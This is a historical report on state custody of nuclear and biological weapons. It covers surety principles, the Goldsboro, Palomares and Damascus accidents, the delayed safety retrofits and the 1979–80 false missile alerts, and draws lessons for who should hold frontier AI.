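# State custody of weapons of mass destruction: accidents, cover-ups, near-misses and what they imply for frontier AI

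## What it means for a state to hold a dangerous capability

Weapons of mass destruction can kill very large numbers of people at once. The term usually covers nuclear weapons, chemical weapons such as nerve agents, and biological weapons, which are germs or natural toxins prepared for release against people, animals or crops. Armies fought with poison gas in the First World War, and the United States built and dropped the first nuclear bombs in 1945. Governments have held such weapons ever since, and have spent nearly all of that time storing, moving, repairing and studying them.

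Custody means physical and legal control of a dangerous capability, together with the duty to prevent accidents, theft and misuse. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* defines it more narrowly, as responsibility for the transfer and movement of a nuclear weapon or its components, and for access to them. The broader definition works better for comparing nuclear weapons with pathogens, since a laboratory can lose control of a pathogen without anyone deliberately moving or stealing it.

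### The four tasks of custody

A holder has to manage safety, security, use control and honest reporting.

Safety is protection against accidents. It is a different property from reliability, which is the chance that a weapon works when its owner wants it to. Safety engineers care about how a weapon fails. They plan for what the Department of Defense calls abnormal environments, such as a plane crash, a fire aboard ship, a lightning strike or a bullet. Nobody expects the weapon to work properly after one of those, only that it will not produce a nuclear explosion. The American requirements are numerical:

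- In normal conditions, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation may not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime.
- In an abnormal environment, it may not exceed one in a million per accident.
- If the conventional explosive inside the weapon goes off at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT may not exceed one in a million.

At those odds, a thousand serious accidents would together have at most about a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a nuclear detonation. Engineers can't confirm odds that low by observing weapons, so they have to argue for them from component tests and analysis. Early Cold War weapons predated the requirements.

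Security is protection against theft, sabotage and leaks. The American standard is to deny unauthorized access and, if that fails, to do whatever it takes to get the weapon back at once. Fences, sensors and guards protect against outsiders. It is harder to protect against insiders, people with authorized access who divert, leak or misuse what they help to guard. Anyone who works unescorted near US nuclear weapons therefore goes through a background investigation, a medical evaluation and an interview, with further checks for as long as they hold the post. Under a two-person rule, whenever someone has access to a weapon, at least two certified people must be present, each able to recognize a wrong or forbidden act by the other.

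Use control is the set of measures that prevent anyone from using a weapon without proper authority. The best-known device is the permissive action link, a lock that blocks arming or launch until someone enters the right code. Crews of US missile submarines and land-based missiles need a code from outside before they can launch. Some weapons destroy their own critical parts if someone tampers with them, though not every weapon has all of these devices. In the United States, the president alone can order nuclear use, and use control offers no protection if the president gives a valid order based on a mistake.

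The Pentagon uses "surety" to mean safety, security and control, but a state that holds a dangerous capability also needs honest reporting, which means telling superiors, legislators and eventually the public when something has gone wrong. *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority* (Feaver 2017), US Senate testimony by a political scientist who had studied nuclear command for some thirty years, shows why. Feaver told senators that past reviews of the American system had found some faulty hardware, but more often problems with rules and people. Units had interpreted rules in ways nobody intended or quietly worked around cumbersome procedures, and senior commanders did not fully understand the results. A state cannot fix such problems until someone admits them. Informed outsiders can also help, and Feaver credits members of Congress with pressing for permissive action links.

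These tasks can conflict. Suppose an air base keeps one nuclear bomb in a locked bunker, and a fire starts inside. Opening the doors to the nearest fire crew is safer, but keeping them shut until vetted people arrive is more secure, because a thief could use a fire as a diversion. If the bomb has a device that disables it when someone forces the casing, the firefighters may trigger the device and leave the base without a working weapon. And if the base gives the town an honest account of the fire the next morning, it reveals where the bomb is. The base could reduce the first conflict by vetting its own fire crew in advance, but then more people would have access.

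A state must also ensure that its nuclear weapons can always be used on a valid order and never go off otherwise, which officials call the always/never dilemma. According to Feaver, both requirements matter for avoiding war, because an enemy who thinks a first strike could disable the arsenal has a reason to strike early. Measures that serve one requirement tend to weaken the other. If a president gives field commanders the authority to fire in advance, an attack on the capital can no longer prevent the weapons from being used, but a confused or disloyal officer has a better chance of starting a war.

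Stricter control from the top does not reliably solve this. Feaver describes a "paradox of control", in which tight restrictions give subordinates a motive to find ways around them. In the bunker, an officer who fears the code will arrive too late has a reason to keep a copy in a drawer, which would make the weapon less secure than the rules suggest. Feaver thinks no single balance is right for all times, and warns against treating the problem as solved.

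### Who holds the weapons

In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, responsibility for the development, production and peacetime custody of nuclear weapons. Within fifteen years, the armed forces had taken over custody of nearly all of the stockpile.

*Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15* is the covering note to a short history of that change, sent to the White House in 1961. In August 1950 some non-nuclear parts of weapons went to bases in Britain, and more followed to ships and other overseas bases. These parts were useless without nuclear components nearby, so in June 1953 President Eisenhower authorized the transfer of a matching number of them. By October 1954 the military's requests would have covered about 45 percent of the stockpile. The commission resisted the transfer of thermonuclear weapons, and in 1955 the president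 let it keep custody of some of the dispersed weapons. A compromise in June 1956 allowed the commission to name military officers as its "custodians", so a civilian agency kept legal custody of those weapons while soldiers guarded them. The transfers set for fiscal years 1960 and 1961 left the commission in control of less than 10 percent of the stockpile.

The history came from the commission, which lost the dispute, and Belk read it as a clumsy plea to keep custody. Still, the sequence of presidential orders is hard to slant. The commission won a partial reprieve in 1955, but later orders left the armed forces with more than 90 percent of the stockpile. The two sides also disagreed about exercises. The commission feared an accidental nuclear explosion and wanted the forces to train with dummy weapons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, replied that training with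 real weapons was essential to readiness and that the safety features were adequate. In November 1960 the president sided with the military, on terms that included reports to the commission.

Today the armed forces have custody of a US nuclear weapon for most of its life. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, designs, builds, transports and dismantles it, but federal employees do little of that work. Under contractor operation, the government owns a weapons site and a company or university runs it. There are eight such sites, with about 59,000 contractor employees, according to *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026) from GAO, Congress's audit office. Three are laboratories that design weapons, four make materials and parts or assemble weapons, and one, in Nevada, runs experiments. The Energy Department as a whole carries out 90 percent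 of its mission this way, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *National Nuclear Security Administration's Management and Operating Contractors Generally Classified Subcontracts* (2026).

According to NNSA's (2026) contract list, the company contracted to run Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, belongs to the research institute Battelle, the University of California and Texas A&M University. At Livermore, the rival design laboratory in California, the University of California shares the work with Bechtel and two other firms. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Management and Operating Contracts* bars contractors from deciding basic government policy or exercising police powers, but allows them to guard the plant. The contract is also supposed to give the government broad rights to intervene in technical and managerial decisions.

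According to the same regulation, the government often has little room to replace a contractor, because the work is unusual and depends on continuity. At Los Alamos, for example, the trade publication Exchange Monitor reported in 2018 that NNSA had canceled the operating contract after a series of safety and management mishaps, years before its last option would have run out. The University of California had been the main partner in the dismissed consortium, and it was also a partner in the one that won the new contract. That may have kept scarce expertise in place or made the penalty a light one, and quite possibly it did both. State custody in the United States already includes a great deal of private management, which complicates any simple comparison between governments and companies.

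Other states kept the work secret and inside the government. The Soviet Union ran its nuclear weapons complex through the deliberately dull-sounding Ministry of Medium Machine Building and left its closed cities off public maps. Such a secret ministry has no outside contractor to dismiss, and no independent legislature asks it for accident reports.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975, bans its members from holding biological weapons at all. It has 189 member states, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Members promise never to develop, produce, acquire or stockpile biological weapons, to destroy any they have or turn them to peaceful use, not to help anyone else obtain them, and to enforce the ban at home.

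According to a background note in CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026), the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) forbids everything relevant to it unless the holder keeps it for a permitted purpose, in types and amounts that fit that purpose. A freezer of anthrax cultures may therefore be lawful in a vaccine laboratory, while one that looks exactly the same may be unlawful in a weapons plant.

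The convention has no inspection system to tell them apart, whereas the chemical weapons treaty has a standing inspectorate. A state that suspects a breach of the convention can consult the other members or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation, including one into itself. Verification has been perhaps the most contentious issue among members for about 25 years. At talks in February 2026, members clearly agreed that the 2027 review conference should set up a group to study verification, but not on what verification should cover, CBW Events reported. The members, who work by consensus, had five negotiating days left after an August session to finish their recommendations, according to *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Those days are December 7 to 11, 2026.

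### Kinds of failure

"Something went wrong" can mean several things. One imaginary government laboratory working on a contagious and deadly virus can illustrate them all.

- Accident: a technician drops a flask, breathes in the virus and dies.
- Near-miss, an event that could have ended in catastrophe had one or a few further things gone wrong: an infected technician cancels a flight abroad at the last minute, for unrelated reasons.
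- Cover-up, the deliberate concealment or false explanation of a failure by those responsible for it: the director tells the health office that the dead technician had ordinary pneumonia.
- Ordinary secrecy: the laboratory refuses to publish its floor plan, and openly says so.
- Deliberate misuse: the ministry orders the staff to release the virus in a village to see how it spreads.

One event can be both an accident and a near-miss, if it kills two people and almost kills a million. Calling something a near-miss also takes judgment, because somebody has to estimate how likely the remaining steps to disaster were, and critics and defenders of a weapons program will often disagree about that.

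Whether secrecy amounts to a cover-up depends on the state's intent, and the evidence of intent is usually in the state's own files. Secrecy also makes a cover-up easier, since the same classification rules that protect a floor plan can hide a death certificate. Disclosure lag, the time between a failure and the first reliable public account of it, is easier to measure because historians can often date both events without determining anyone's motives.

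Deliberate misuse differs from the other risks because it can happen without any failure of security. An insider who steals a flask has to get past the guards, but when the government itself orders the release, the guards, locks and codes may all be working perfectly.

### The question for frontier AI

Calls to place frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, under government control grew in 2026. The dispute is largely about custody. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, in The Cairo Review, treats the main issues as who holds the systems, who may release them and who gets access. The weapons record can help in judging whether a state would be a trustworthy holder, because it is one of the few long records of states guarding something that could cause a catastrophe. Scholars already use nuclear history for guidance, and *The Nuclear Analogy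 in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so. Critics of the comparison object that AI has uses across the whole economy, that it is digital and hard to detect, and that private firms do much of the research. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that a precedent can still supply warnings and useful concepts, even where nobody could copy the policy itself.

The record is relevant to the question only if it shows how failures happen, how often they happen, and how governments compare with other holders. The cause matters because a fault in a bomb's wiring has no obvious counterpart in software, whereas someone in charge could hide bad news in any organization. Frequency is harder to establish. Ten known accidents among a hundred weapons is a much higher rate than ten among thirty thousand, and the count leaves out any accidents the holders have kept hidden. A poor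 record for governments would not show that companies do better without evidence about private holders of similar hazards, under similar pressure and with similar chances of being caught.

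## Accidents with US nuclear weapons and the design changes they forced

A nuclear bomb is hard to set off by accident. In the usual design, a shell of ordinary explosive surrounds a core of plutonium or enriched uranium. Detonators all over the shell must fire at the same instant so that the shock wave squeezes the core evenly and starts a runaway chain reaction. If a fire or a fall sets off the shell at a single point, the wave pushes from one side only. According to Reese's *DoD nuclear mishaps*, a military summary of accidents between 1950 and 1980, the blast should then wreck the bomb and scatter the core without any nuclear yield.

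A crash could therefore cause a nuclear explosion in two main ways. The design might give some yield even when the shell goes off at only one point, or the crash might cause the bomb's electrical system to fire all the detonators together. Engineers worried about both, and the best-documented close call involved the electrical system.

### How a bomb arms itself

A bomb dropped on purpose from an American bomber around 1960 went through roughly these steps:

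1. The crew set a control box in the aircraft to "arm", which turned the Arm/Safe switch inside the bomb.
2. The crew released the bomb. As it fell away, lines tied to the aircraft pulled out safety pins and started a generator inside it.
3. A parachute opened to slow the fall, and a timer ran down.
4. The timer started a high-voltage battery, which supplied the power to fire the detonators.
5. At the target, a fuze sent the firing signal.

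After a bomb is released, the remaining arming steps happen automatically, whether or not anybody meant to drop it. Safety engineers like steps that depend on the bomb falling thousands of feet under a parachute because this never happens to a bomb in a bunker, though it may happen to one in a disintegrating aircraft.

As a further protection, crews carried the nuclear core of early American bombs separately, in a capsule, and inserted it only when they might need it. In August 1950 a B-29 carrying a bomb had trouble with its propellers and landing gear on takeoff from an air base in California. It crashed while attempting an emergency landing and caught fire, and after 12 to 15 minutes the bomb's explosive blew up. The crash and the blast killed 19 people, but a nuclear explosion was impossible because there was no capsule aboard.

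From late 1956 the armed forces received sealed-pit weapons, which have the core permanently built in. They were quicker to use, but any crash now involved a fully assembled bomb. If the outer explosive went off, it could also spread plutonium, which is dangerous to inhale even in tiny amounts.

Senior officials were slow to understand this. President Eisenhower and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs gave Britain's prime minister, Harold Macmillan, optimistic assurances about weapons safety without knowing that the new design was coming, according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014). (The archive is a Washington research group that obtains and publishes government records.) Lewis Strauss, who headed the Atomic Energy Commission, pointed out what they had missed. He warned that a crash could scatter plutonium and might force an evacuation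 and a clean-up. In 1958 the Joint Chiefs answered that a detonation required four separate control mechanisms to operate, and called the risk a "negligible factor".

Meanwhile, the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, was planning to keep some of them in the air around the clock with live weapons aboard. This practice, called airborne alert, greatly increased the time complete bombs spent in flight and in midair refueling.

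The always/never dilemma explains why the military accepted the extra danger. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) reprints a 1967 memo by Jack Howard of Sandia, the New Mexico laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons. The memo describes the problem of building a weapon that its users could turn from "perfectly safe" to "perfectly reliable" with very little time or effort. A bomb with its core in a separate box is safer, but it takes longer to prepare, and an enemy's missiles might arrive before it is ready. Carl Carlson, a young physicist who apparently drafted a Sandia safety study in 1959, thought that keeping weapons on high readiness made safety "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages".

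### Goldsboro, January 1961

On January 24, 1961, the right wing of a B-52 on airborne alert failed near Goldsboro, North Carolina. Three of the eight crew died, and two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs fell out as the aircraft broke up. Each had a yield of nearly four megatons, about 250 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

Sandia staff gathered information at the site from that day until January 31, according to the laboratory's *Accident Report of B52G Near Seymour Johnson Air Force Base North Carolina* (1961). Two Sandia engineers, J. M. de Montmollin and W. R. Hoagland, then worked out from the recovered parts how far each bomb had got. The National Security Archive summarizes their findings, which come to this:

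| Step | Bomb 1 | Bomb 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Breakup of the aircraft starts the fuzing sequence | Yes | Yes |
| Parachute opens | Yes | No |
| Timer starts the high-voltage battery | Yes | No |
| Arm/Safe switch | Stayed at "safe" | At "safe" during the fall; the impact turned its indicator to "armed" and damaged its contacts |

Bomb 1 landed almost intact. The breakup had pulled out its pins much as a deliberate release would have, and the bomb then "went through a normal sequence of events", according to another Sandia report published by the National Security Archive (2022). It sent a firing signal when it hit the ground, according to *Document Reveals 1961 Nuclear Close Call Over North Carolina*, which draws on reporting in the Guardian. The open Arm/Safe switch stopped the signal. Wikipedia's article *1961 Goldsboro B-52 crash* adds that neither bomb had opened its reservoir of tritium,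 a gas that boosts the yield.

Bomb 2 fell free and broke apart in waterlogged farmland. Excavators dug to 50 feet without recovering a part that contained uranium, and the Air Force later bought the right to stop anyone from digging there. The bomb was not close to a nuclear explosion, because its high-voltage battery never started. But its switch had turned to "armed", which proved that a violent enough shock could do the same to the switch in Bomb 1, which was of the same kind.

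People have drawn opposite conclusions from these facts. Parker Jones, a Sandia safety supervisor, reviewed the accident in 1969 and wrote that one simple low-voltage switch "stood between the United States and a major catastrophe". He thought a short circuit during the breakup could plausibly have closed the switch, and concluded that the Mark 39 "did not possess adequate safety for the airborne alert role". Robert McNamara, the defense secretary at the time of the crash, later said that an explosion was avoided only because two wires happened not to cross.

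The other reading is that the safeguard worked. Engineers had installed the switch to keep a bomb nobody had armed from detonating, and the bomb did not detonate. Reese takes this view and credits such devices with preventing arming at Goldsboro.

Both sides accept that the switch held, but they disagree about how much protection was left. Accounts differ on how many safety switches the bomb had, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group, mentions counts of both four and six. The number matters less than whether the safeguards could fail together. The pins, the parachute and the timer all responded to the bomb's leaving the aircraft, so the breakup alone could defeat all of them. The switch was the only important barrier that depended on something else, and Bomb 2 showed that it was vulnerable to shock. Jones is more convincing on whether the design was adequate.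 How close Bomb 1 came to detonating is much harder to say, because nobody has a good figure for the chance of the short circuit that Jones feared.

Sandia had already designed a modification kit that would have improved the bomb's response to such a crash, but the Air Force had not yet installed it. After the crash, the Air Force took bombs of this type off duty until it had modified them. Stevens, who spent three decades at Sandia working mainly on weapons safety, knew of no procedure, then or later, for checking that such fixes reached the weapons on time.

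The official summary mentioned the crash, the parachute and the easement, but left out the arming steps. Jones's verdict came out in 2013, after the journalist Eric Schlosser obtained it through a freedom of information request. The public therefore waited 52 years to learn the most important fact about the accident.

### Palomares, Thule and Damascus

The next two big accidents spread plutonium, as Strauss had feared. On January 17, 1966, a B-52 collided with its refueling tanker over Palomares in Spain, and seven of the eleven crew on the two planes died. The bomber was carrying four hydrogen bombs. One came down on land without exploding, and sailors recovered another from the sea in April. The other two hit the ground and their conventional explosive went off, scattering radioactive material. The United States shipped about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation home for storage.

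Two years later, on January 21, 1968, a B-52 crashed on the sea ice about seven miles from the American air base at Thule in Greenland. One of the seven crew died. Fire destroyed all four bombs, and their conventional explosive detonated, contaminating the ice. A four-month clean-up operation shipped about 237,000 cubic feet of ice, snow, water and debris to the United States. Reese reports that environmental readings were normal afterwards, but that nobody knew how much contamination the crash had dispersed.

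The Strategic Air Command cut back airborne alert after Palomares and ended the flights after Thule. The accidents were only part of the reason. The flights were also getting more expensive, and land-based missiles had taken over some of the targets that bombers on alert were meant to hit quickly. It is unclear whether contaminating the territory of two allies would have been enough to end the flights if the military had still badly needed them.

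Missiles in silos also had accidents. In December 1964, during a repair at a Minuteman missile site in South Dakota, repeatedly removing and reinserting a fuse set off a small rocket, which knocked the warhead 75 feet to the floor of the silo. The Air Force was ready to lift it out without help until an expert from the Livermore laboratory advised waiting for people who knew the design. Rocket engineers feared that static electricity could set something off during the lift. Sandia recommended that in future the laboratories send help at the first sign of trouble, whether or not anyone had asked for it.

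Reese recounts that in September 1980, near Damascus, Arkansas, a repairman working on a Titan II missile dropped a heavy wrench socket, which rolled off a platform, fell down the silo and punctured a fuel tank. Hours later the leaking fuel exploded, killing one airman, injuring 21 other people and throwing the warhead out of the silo. The warhead's safety features worked, and it did not detonate or release any radioactive material.

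### How safe is safe enough?

Until 1968, a typical military requirement limited the chance of a premature nuclear detonation to one in a million, but did not specify whether the limit applied to each weapon or each accident. Sandia's designers had meant each accident, but Carl Walske, who chaired the committee that linked the Defense Department with the Atomic Energy Commission, saw that a critic could apply the figure to each weapon. A stockpile of 10,000 weapons would then carry a total risk of about one in a hundred, which no politician could defend.

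Walske's letter of March 14, 1968, supplied the missing units and the limits that still apply: "1 in 10⁹ per warhead lifetime" in normal conditions and one in a million "per warhead exposure or accident" in abnormal conditions.

A 1987 history by Sandia's R. N. Brodie, which the National Security Archive obtained and summarized, gives what looks like a different rule. In that version, a stockpile of at least 10,000 weapons should run a risk of at most one in a million each year, in normal and abnormal environments alike. The two versions roughly agree once the units match:

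- *Normal conditions.* One in a billion per weapon, multiplied by 10,000 weapons, comes to one in 100,000 over the weapons' lifetime. If they serve for about ten years, that is one in a million per year.
- *Accidents.* One in a million per exposed weapon comes to one in a million per year only if accidents expose about one weapon a year.

The assumption about accidents is less certain than the one about lifetimes. Reese lists 32 accidents in 31 years, though others dispute that count. Some involved no complete weapon, but Palomares and Thule involved four complete weapons each.

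Not everyone used the numerical limit. In 1972 the Army wanted approval for Safeguard, a system of nuclear-tipped missiles meant to shoot down incoming warheads. At a Pentagon meeting, an Army briefer presented a looser limit than Walske's for the system as a whole. Walske asked whether anyone could support even that figure. After a silence, Stevens said that the hardware's behavior in an accident was unpredictable. The chairman of the Army's safety committee then said that the committee used qualitative standards and did not recognize Walske's numbers. Walske ordered a special review, which found a single fault in the launch circuits of one of the missiles that could have burned through an open safety switch and triggered the launch functions.

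### Strong links, weak links and coded locks

Engineers could not foresee every path that current might take through a crushed or burning bomb, so Sandia developed a design meant to fail safely whatever the path. The parts that fire the detonators sit inside an exclusion region, a compartment that keeps out stray electricity. Power can enter only through strong links, tough switches that stay open until they receive a unique signal. The weapon's ordinary power supply cannot produce that signal, even if a short circuit connects it to the switch. The design therefore addresses the fault that Jones had feared in the Mark 39.

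Even a strong link will fail in a hot enough fire, so the compartment also contains weak links, which are parts the detonators need in order to work. Engineers design the weak links to fail from heat before the strong link does, so the detonators cannot work even if the strong link later melts shut. They package the two kinds of link close together because the scheme fails if the fire reaches one much sooner than the other.

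Insensitive explosives are stable enough not to go off on impact or in a fire, so a crash like the one at Palomares should leave the plutonium core in the wreckage instead of blowing it across farmland. Some newer weapons also have a fire-resistant container around the core.

Permissive action links, the coded locks described in the previous section, protect against unauthorized use. Members of Congress who toured NATO bases in late 1960 worried about American weapons in Europe, where a few US custodians nominally held bombs that allied forces would deliver. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered the locks for weapons assigned to NATO. The armed services resented them and insisted on changing the name from "prescribed" to "permissive" action link.

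Sandia kept the lock separate from the safety switch. Both work by breaking a circuit, but they should complete it at different times. The lock should do so soon after a valid order arrives, so that the crew is ready, and the safety switch only once the weapon is on its way to the target. If one device did both jobs, a crew that entered the code early would also remove the protection against a crash.

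Old aircraft could undo the benefit of new bombs. Some F-4 fighters on alert for NATO carried a version of the B61 bomb with the new safety hardware, but the aircraft could not send the unique signal in flight. Stevens wanted the loading crew to give the signal on the ground, as late as possible. The Air Force instead used a bypass switch on the bomb's case during loading, which left the bombs on peacetime alert without one of their two protections against a nuclear detonation.

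### Sixteen years to fix known problems

New designs did not make the thousands of older weapons already on alert any safer, and people who pointed this out were often unwelcome. In the 1960s Tom Brumleve, an engineer at Sandia's California site, complained in a memo titled "Let's Get Serious About Nuclear Safety" that far more of the staff assessed whether weapons would work than whether they were safe. Managers recalled the memo and put a single copy in a permanent file. But they acted on some of it, and in early 1968 held what Stevens believes was Sandia's first management review of nuclear safety.

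By the end of 1973 Bob Peurifoy, Sandia's new director of weapon development, had concluded that the bombs and other air-delivered weapons were a high risk. He proposed refitting the older bombs with the new safety system. Two of Sandia's vice presidents objected that a refit would suggest the laboratory had been imperfect, and that new weapons would replace the old ones anyway. Glenn Fowler, the vice president in charge of Peurifoy's work, still took the case to Washington and put it in writing on November 15, 1974.

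The Fowler letter proposed a ten-year program to retire or refit seven types of air-delivered weapon and replace four others. In the meantime, Fowler wanted the government to tell the defense secretary about the risk and to limit alert duty with these weapons to missions "absolutely required for national security reasons". Stevens described the response as "mostly delaying actions". When Sandia showed senior officials circuit boards from weapons that had burned or been crushed, two of the officials became openly angry. One was Donald Cotter, who had helped develop the coded locks at Sandia and by then held Walske's old post.

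A joint study of the whole stockpile followed in 1975 and 1976. By Brodie's account, the reviewers could not predict for any weapon how severe an accident would have to be to cause a nuclear detonation. Senior officials took comfort that none had happened yet, though this was weak evidence of safety, and settled for more studies and gradual improvement. Sandia then named four weapons that needed urgent attention: the B28 and B53 bombs and the Nike Hercules and Genie air-defense weapons. The Titan II that exploded at Damascus carried the missile version of the B53. The Defense Department accepted the recommendations in principle in 1979, and the stockpile became safer, but the same four weapons were still a concern when Brodie wrote in 1987.

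By then the dispute had moved to the Short-Range Attack Missile (SRAM), which bombers on ground alert carried with a W69 warhead. In February 1988 Peurifoy wrote to the Energy Department, asking to brief the council that oversees the stockpile, and got no reply. A review for the department, led by the consultant Gordon Moe, found that attention to safety had waned and that the risk of an accident was unacceptably high. Sandia's president, Irwin Welber, then wrote a letter of concern, but he softened the draft and sent it to a less senior official to keep relations friendly, and he got no reply either.

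Luck helped break the deadlock. In April 1989 Senator John Glenn, who was in New Mexico campaigning for a colleague, heard Peurifoy's briefing and offered to raise the matter with the new energy secretary. In the spring of 1990 the directors of the weapons laboratories told congressional committees of their concern. On May 25 the Washington Post reported that the Pentagon had decided to leave the missiles on alert. In June Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered them off the alert bombers while a joint study was completed. The Pentagon had insisted that the study estimate the risk in numbers, over the Energy Department's objection that nobody could. In July the study still found the missiles' safety inadequate, and in December Cheney made the ban on loading them in peacetime permanent.

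Stevens took part in these quarrels and admits that others may see them differently. But both departments made the finding against the SRAM, and a panel of three physicists appointed by Congress, Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, reached a similar view of the whole stockpile. The panel reported in December 1990 that serious safety problems had gone unaddressed for at least a decade after officials knew of them. New computer models also suggested that, for some warheads, an accidental nuclear detonation was more likely than experts had believed. By then, only about a quarter of American warheads had insensitive explosives, and a tenth had fire-resistant containers for the core.

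The engineers understood the problem and had most of the remedy by 1974, but they had no way to make senior officials act. On the SRAM, officials acted only after a chance visit from a senator and a newspaper story.

### The Minot–Barksdale flight

Better hardware also didn't prevent simpler mistakes. In 2007 the Air Force accidentally flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, where they sat unguarded for hours, according to the National Security Archive. Strong links and insensitive explosives were irrelevant because nothing crashed or burned. This was a failure of security, which depends on people knowing which missiles are nuclear and need guarding. The incident eventually led to a major shake-up of the Air Force's leadership.

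## False warnings and mistaken launches

A government could start a nuclear war with weapons that work exactly as designed, by firing them in response to an attack that was not happening. The end of airborne alert made the American military more dependent on its warning system. In *False Missile Alerts*, Defense Secretary Brown (1980) explained to President Carter that an attack could destroy bombers waiting on the ground, so their crews now had to prepare for takeoff at any sign of incoming missiles, however doubtful.

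### How a warning reaches the president

Two US senators investigated the system after a run of false alarms. In 1980, according to Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a warning moved through these steps:

1. Satellites detect the heat of burning rocket motors shortly after launch.
2. Radars pick up the missiles themselves some minutes later. This is an important cross-check, because radar depends on a different physical effect.
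3. Computers at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command in Colorado, analyze the data and send the results to the Pentagon, a backup center in Maryland and the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska. The satellites and some of the radars also feed all four command posts directly.
4. Duty officers at the four posts confer by telephone. If they can't dismiss the threat, they call a threat assessment conference, which brings in more senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The last level is a missile attack conference, which includes the president.

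False signals were routine. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, the command posts held 3,703 conferences about signals such as natural heat sources and sensor adjustments, and another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America. Only four alarms reached the second level, and nobody had ever called a missile attack conference. The causes of the four alarms were a piece of rocket falling out of orbit, a set of test data, a Soviet training launch and a faulty chip.

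A missile from Soviet territory would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and satellites could give warning for most of that time. A missile from a submarine near the coast would allow far less warning. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), one early system for detecting submarine launches gave three to seven minutes of warning, and the president would also have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation.

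At four in the morning on October 3, 1979, the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, to report a missile off the Oregon coast. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) described wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". The rules required the duty officer to bring Brzezinski and Defense Secretary Harold Brown into the call, but the officer held back because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

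Waiting for impact is the surest test of an alarm, because a false one produces no explosions. A government that launches before impact gives up that test, and it can't recall its missiles. It may still want to launch early, since a real attack could destroy missiles in their silos and kill the people with authority to fire them. Bruce Blair, a critic of the American command system, argued that safeguards weakened in the late 1970s, when "launch under attack" became an established option in US war plans. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that several errors may eventually coincide, and that the people in charge would have only minutes to sort them out.

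### The test data of November 1979

On November 9, 1979, software simulating a Soviet attack got into NORAD's live warning display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion, because the software was meant for testing NORAD's computers and nobody could explain why it crossed into the live display. NORAD's commander later admitted that engineers could not reproduce the exact failure.

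Officers at NORAD could not immediately tell that the attack was simulated. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post for nuclear war, without the president aboard. Brown told Carter that direct lines from the sensors had exposed the error, according to the account Odom forwarded to Brzezinski in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within sixty seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that NORAD was sending data showing more than 200 submarine-launched missiles, while the radars had detected none.

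Brown wrote that officers had conclusively judged the attack false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD took eight minutes to become confident of this. Either delay would have used most or all of the warning time for a missile from a nearby submarine.

Brown also told Carter that a new rule on connecting test computers had made a repeat impossible. Four months later, on March 5 and 6, 1980, test data entered the system as real twice more, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). In the second case, an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position. Officers recognized the mistake at once, partly because the new precautions had given everyone involved 72 hours' notice of the test.

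Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained privately that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Washington was about to ask its NATO allies to accept new missiles in Europe and worried that Moscow would exploit the incident. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979) therefore supplied talking points for the allies, which mentioned the fighters but left out the takeoff of the president's command aircraft.

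### The faulty chip of June 1980

A failing 46-cent chip caused the next alarms. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a filler message to check that the lines were working. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the numbers of missiles, and the chip began changing some of the zeros to twos at random. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so officers there could not see the false numbers they were sending.

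The longest alarm came on June 3. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russia's nuclear forces, reconstructed it from declassified records in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023):

- *2:25 a.m., Washington time.* SAC's display shows two submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later it shows 200.
- *2:27.* SAC orders its alert crews to their aircraft and has them start the engines.
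- *2:28.* NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything. SAC soon has the crews shut down the engines but keeps them aboard.
- *2:37.* The Pentagon's display shows 200 missiles. It later shows 220 more that have supposedly already landed.
- *2:40.* NORAD assesses the information as false.
- *2:49.* The Pentagon duty officer nevertheless calls a threat assessment conference.
- *2:51.* An airborne command post takes off in the Pacific.
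- *2:57.* The conference ends, and SAC ends its own alert a minute later.

A famous story told by Robert Gates, later a defense secretary, probably also took place that night. In his account, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report first 250 missiles and then 2,200, and Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when Odom told him it was a false alarm. The National Security Archive's 2012 account placed the call in November 1979, but Podvig connects it with June 3, which fits the hour in Gates's story.

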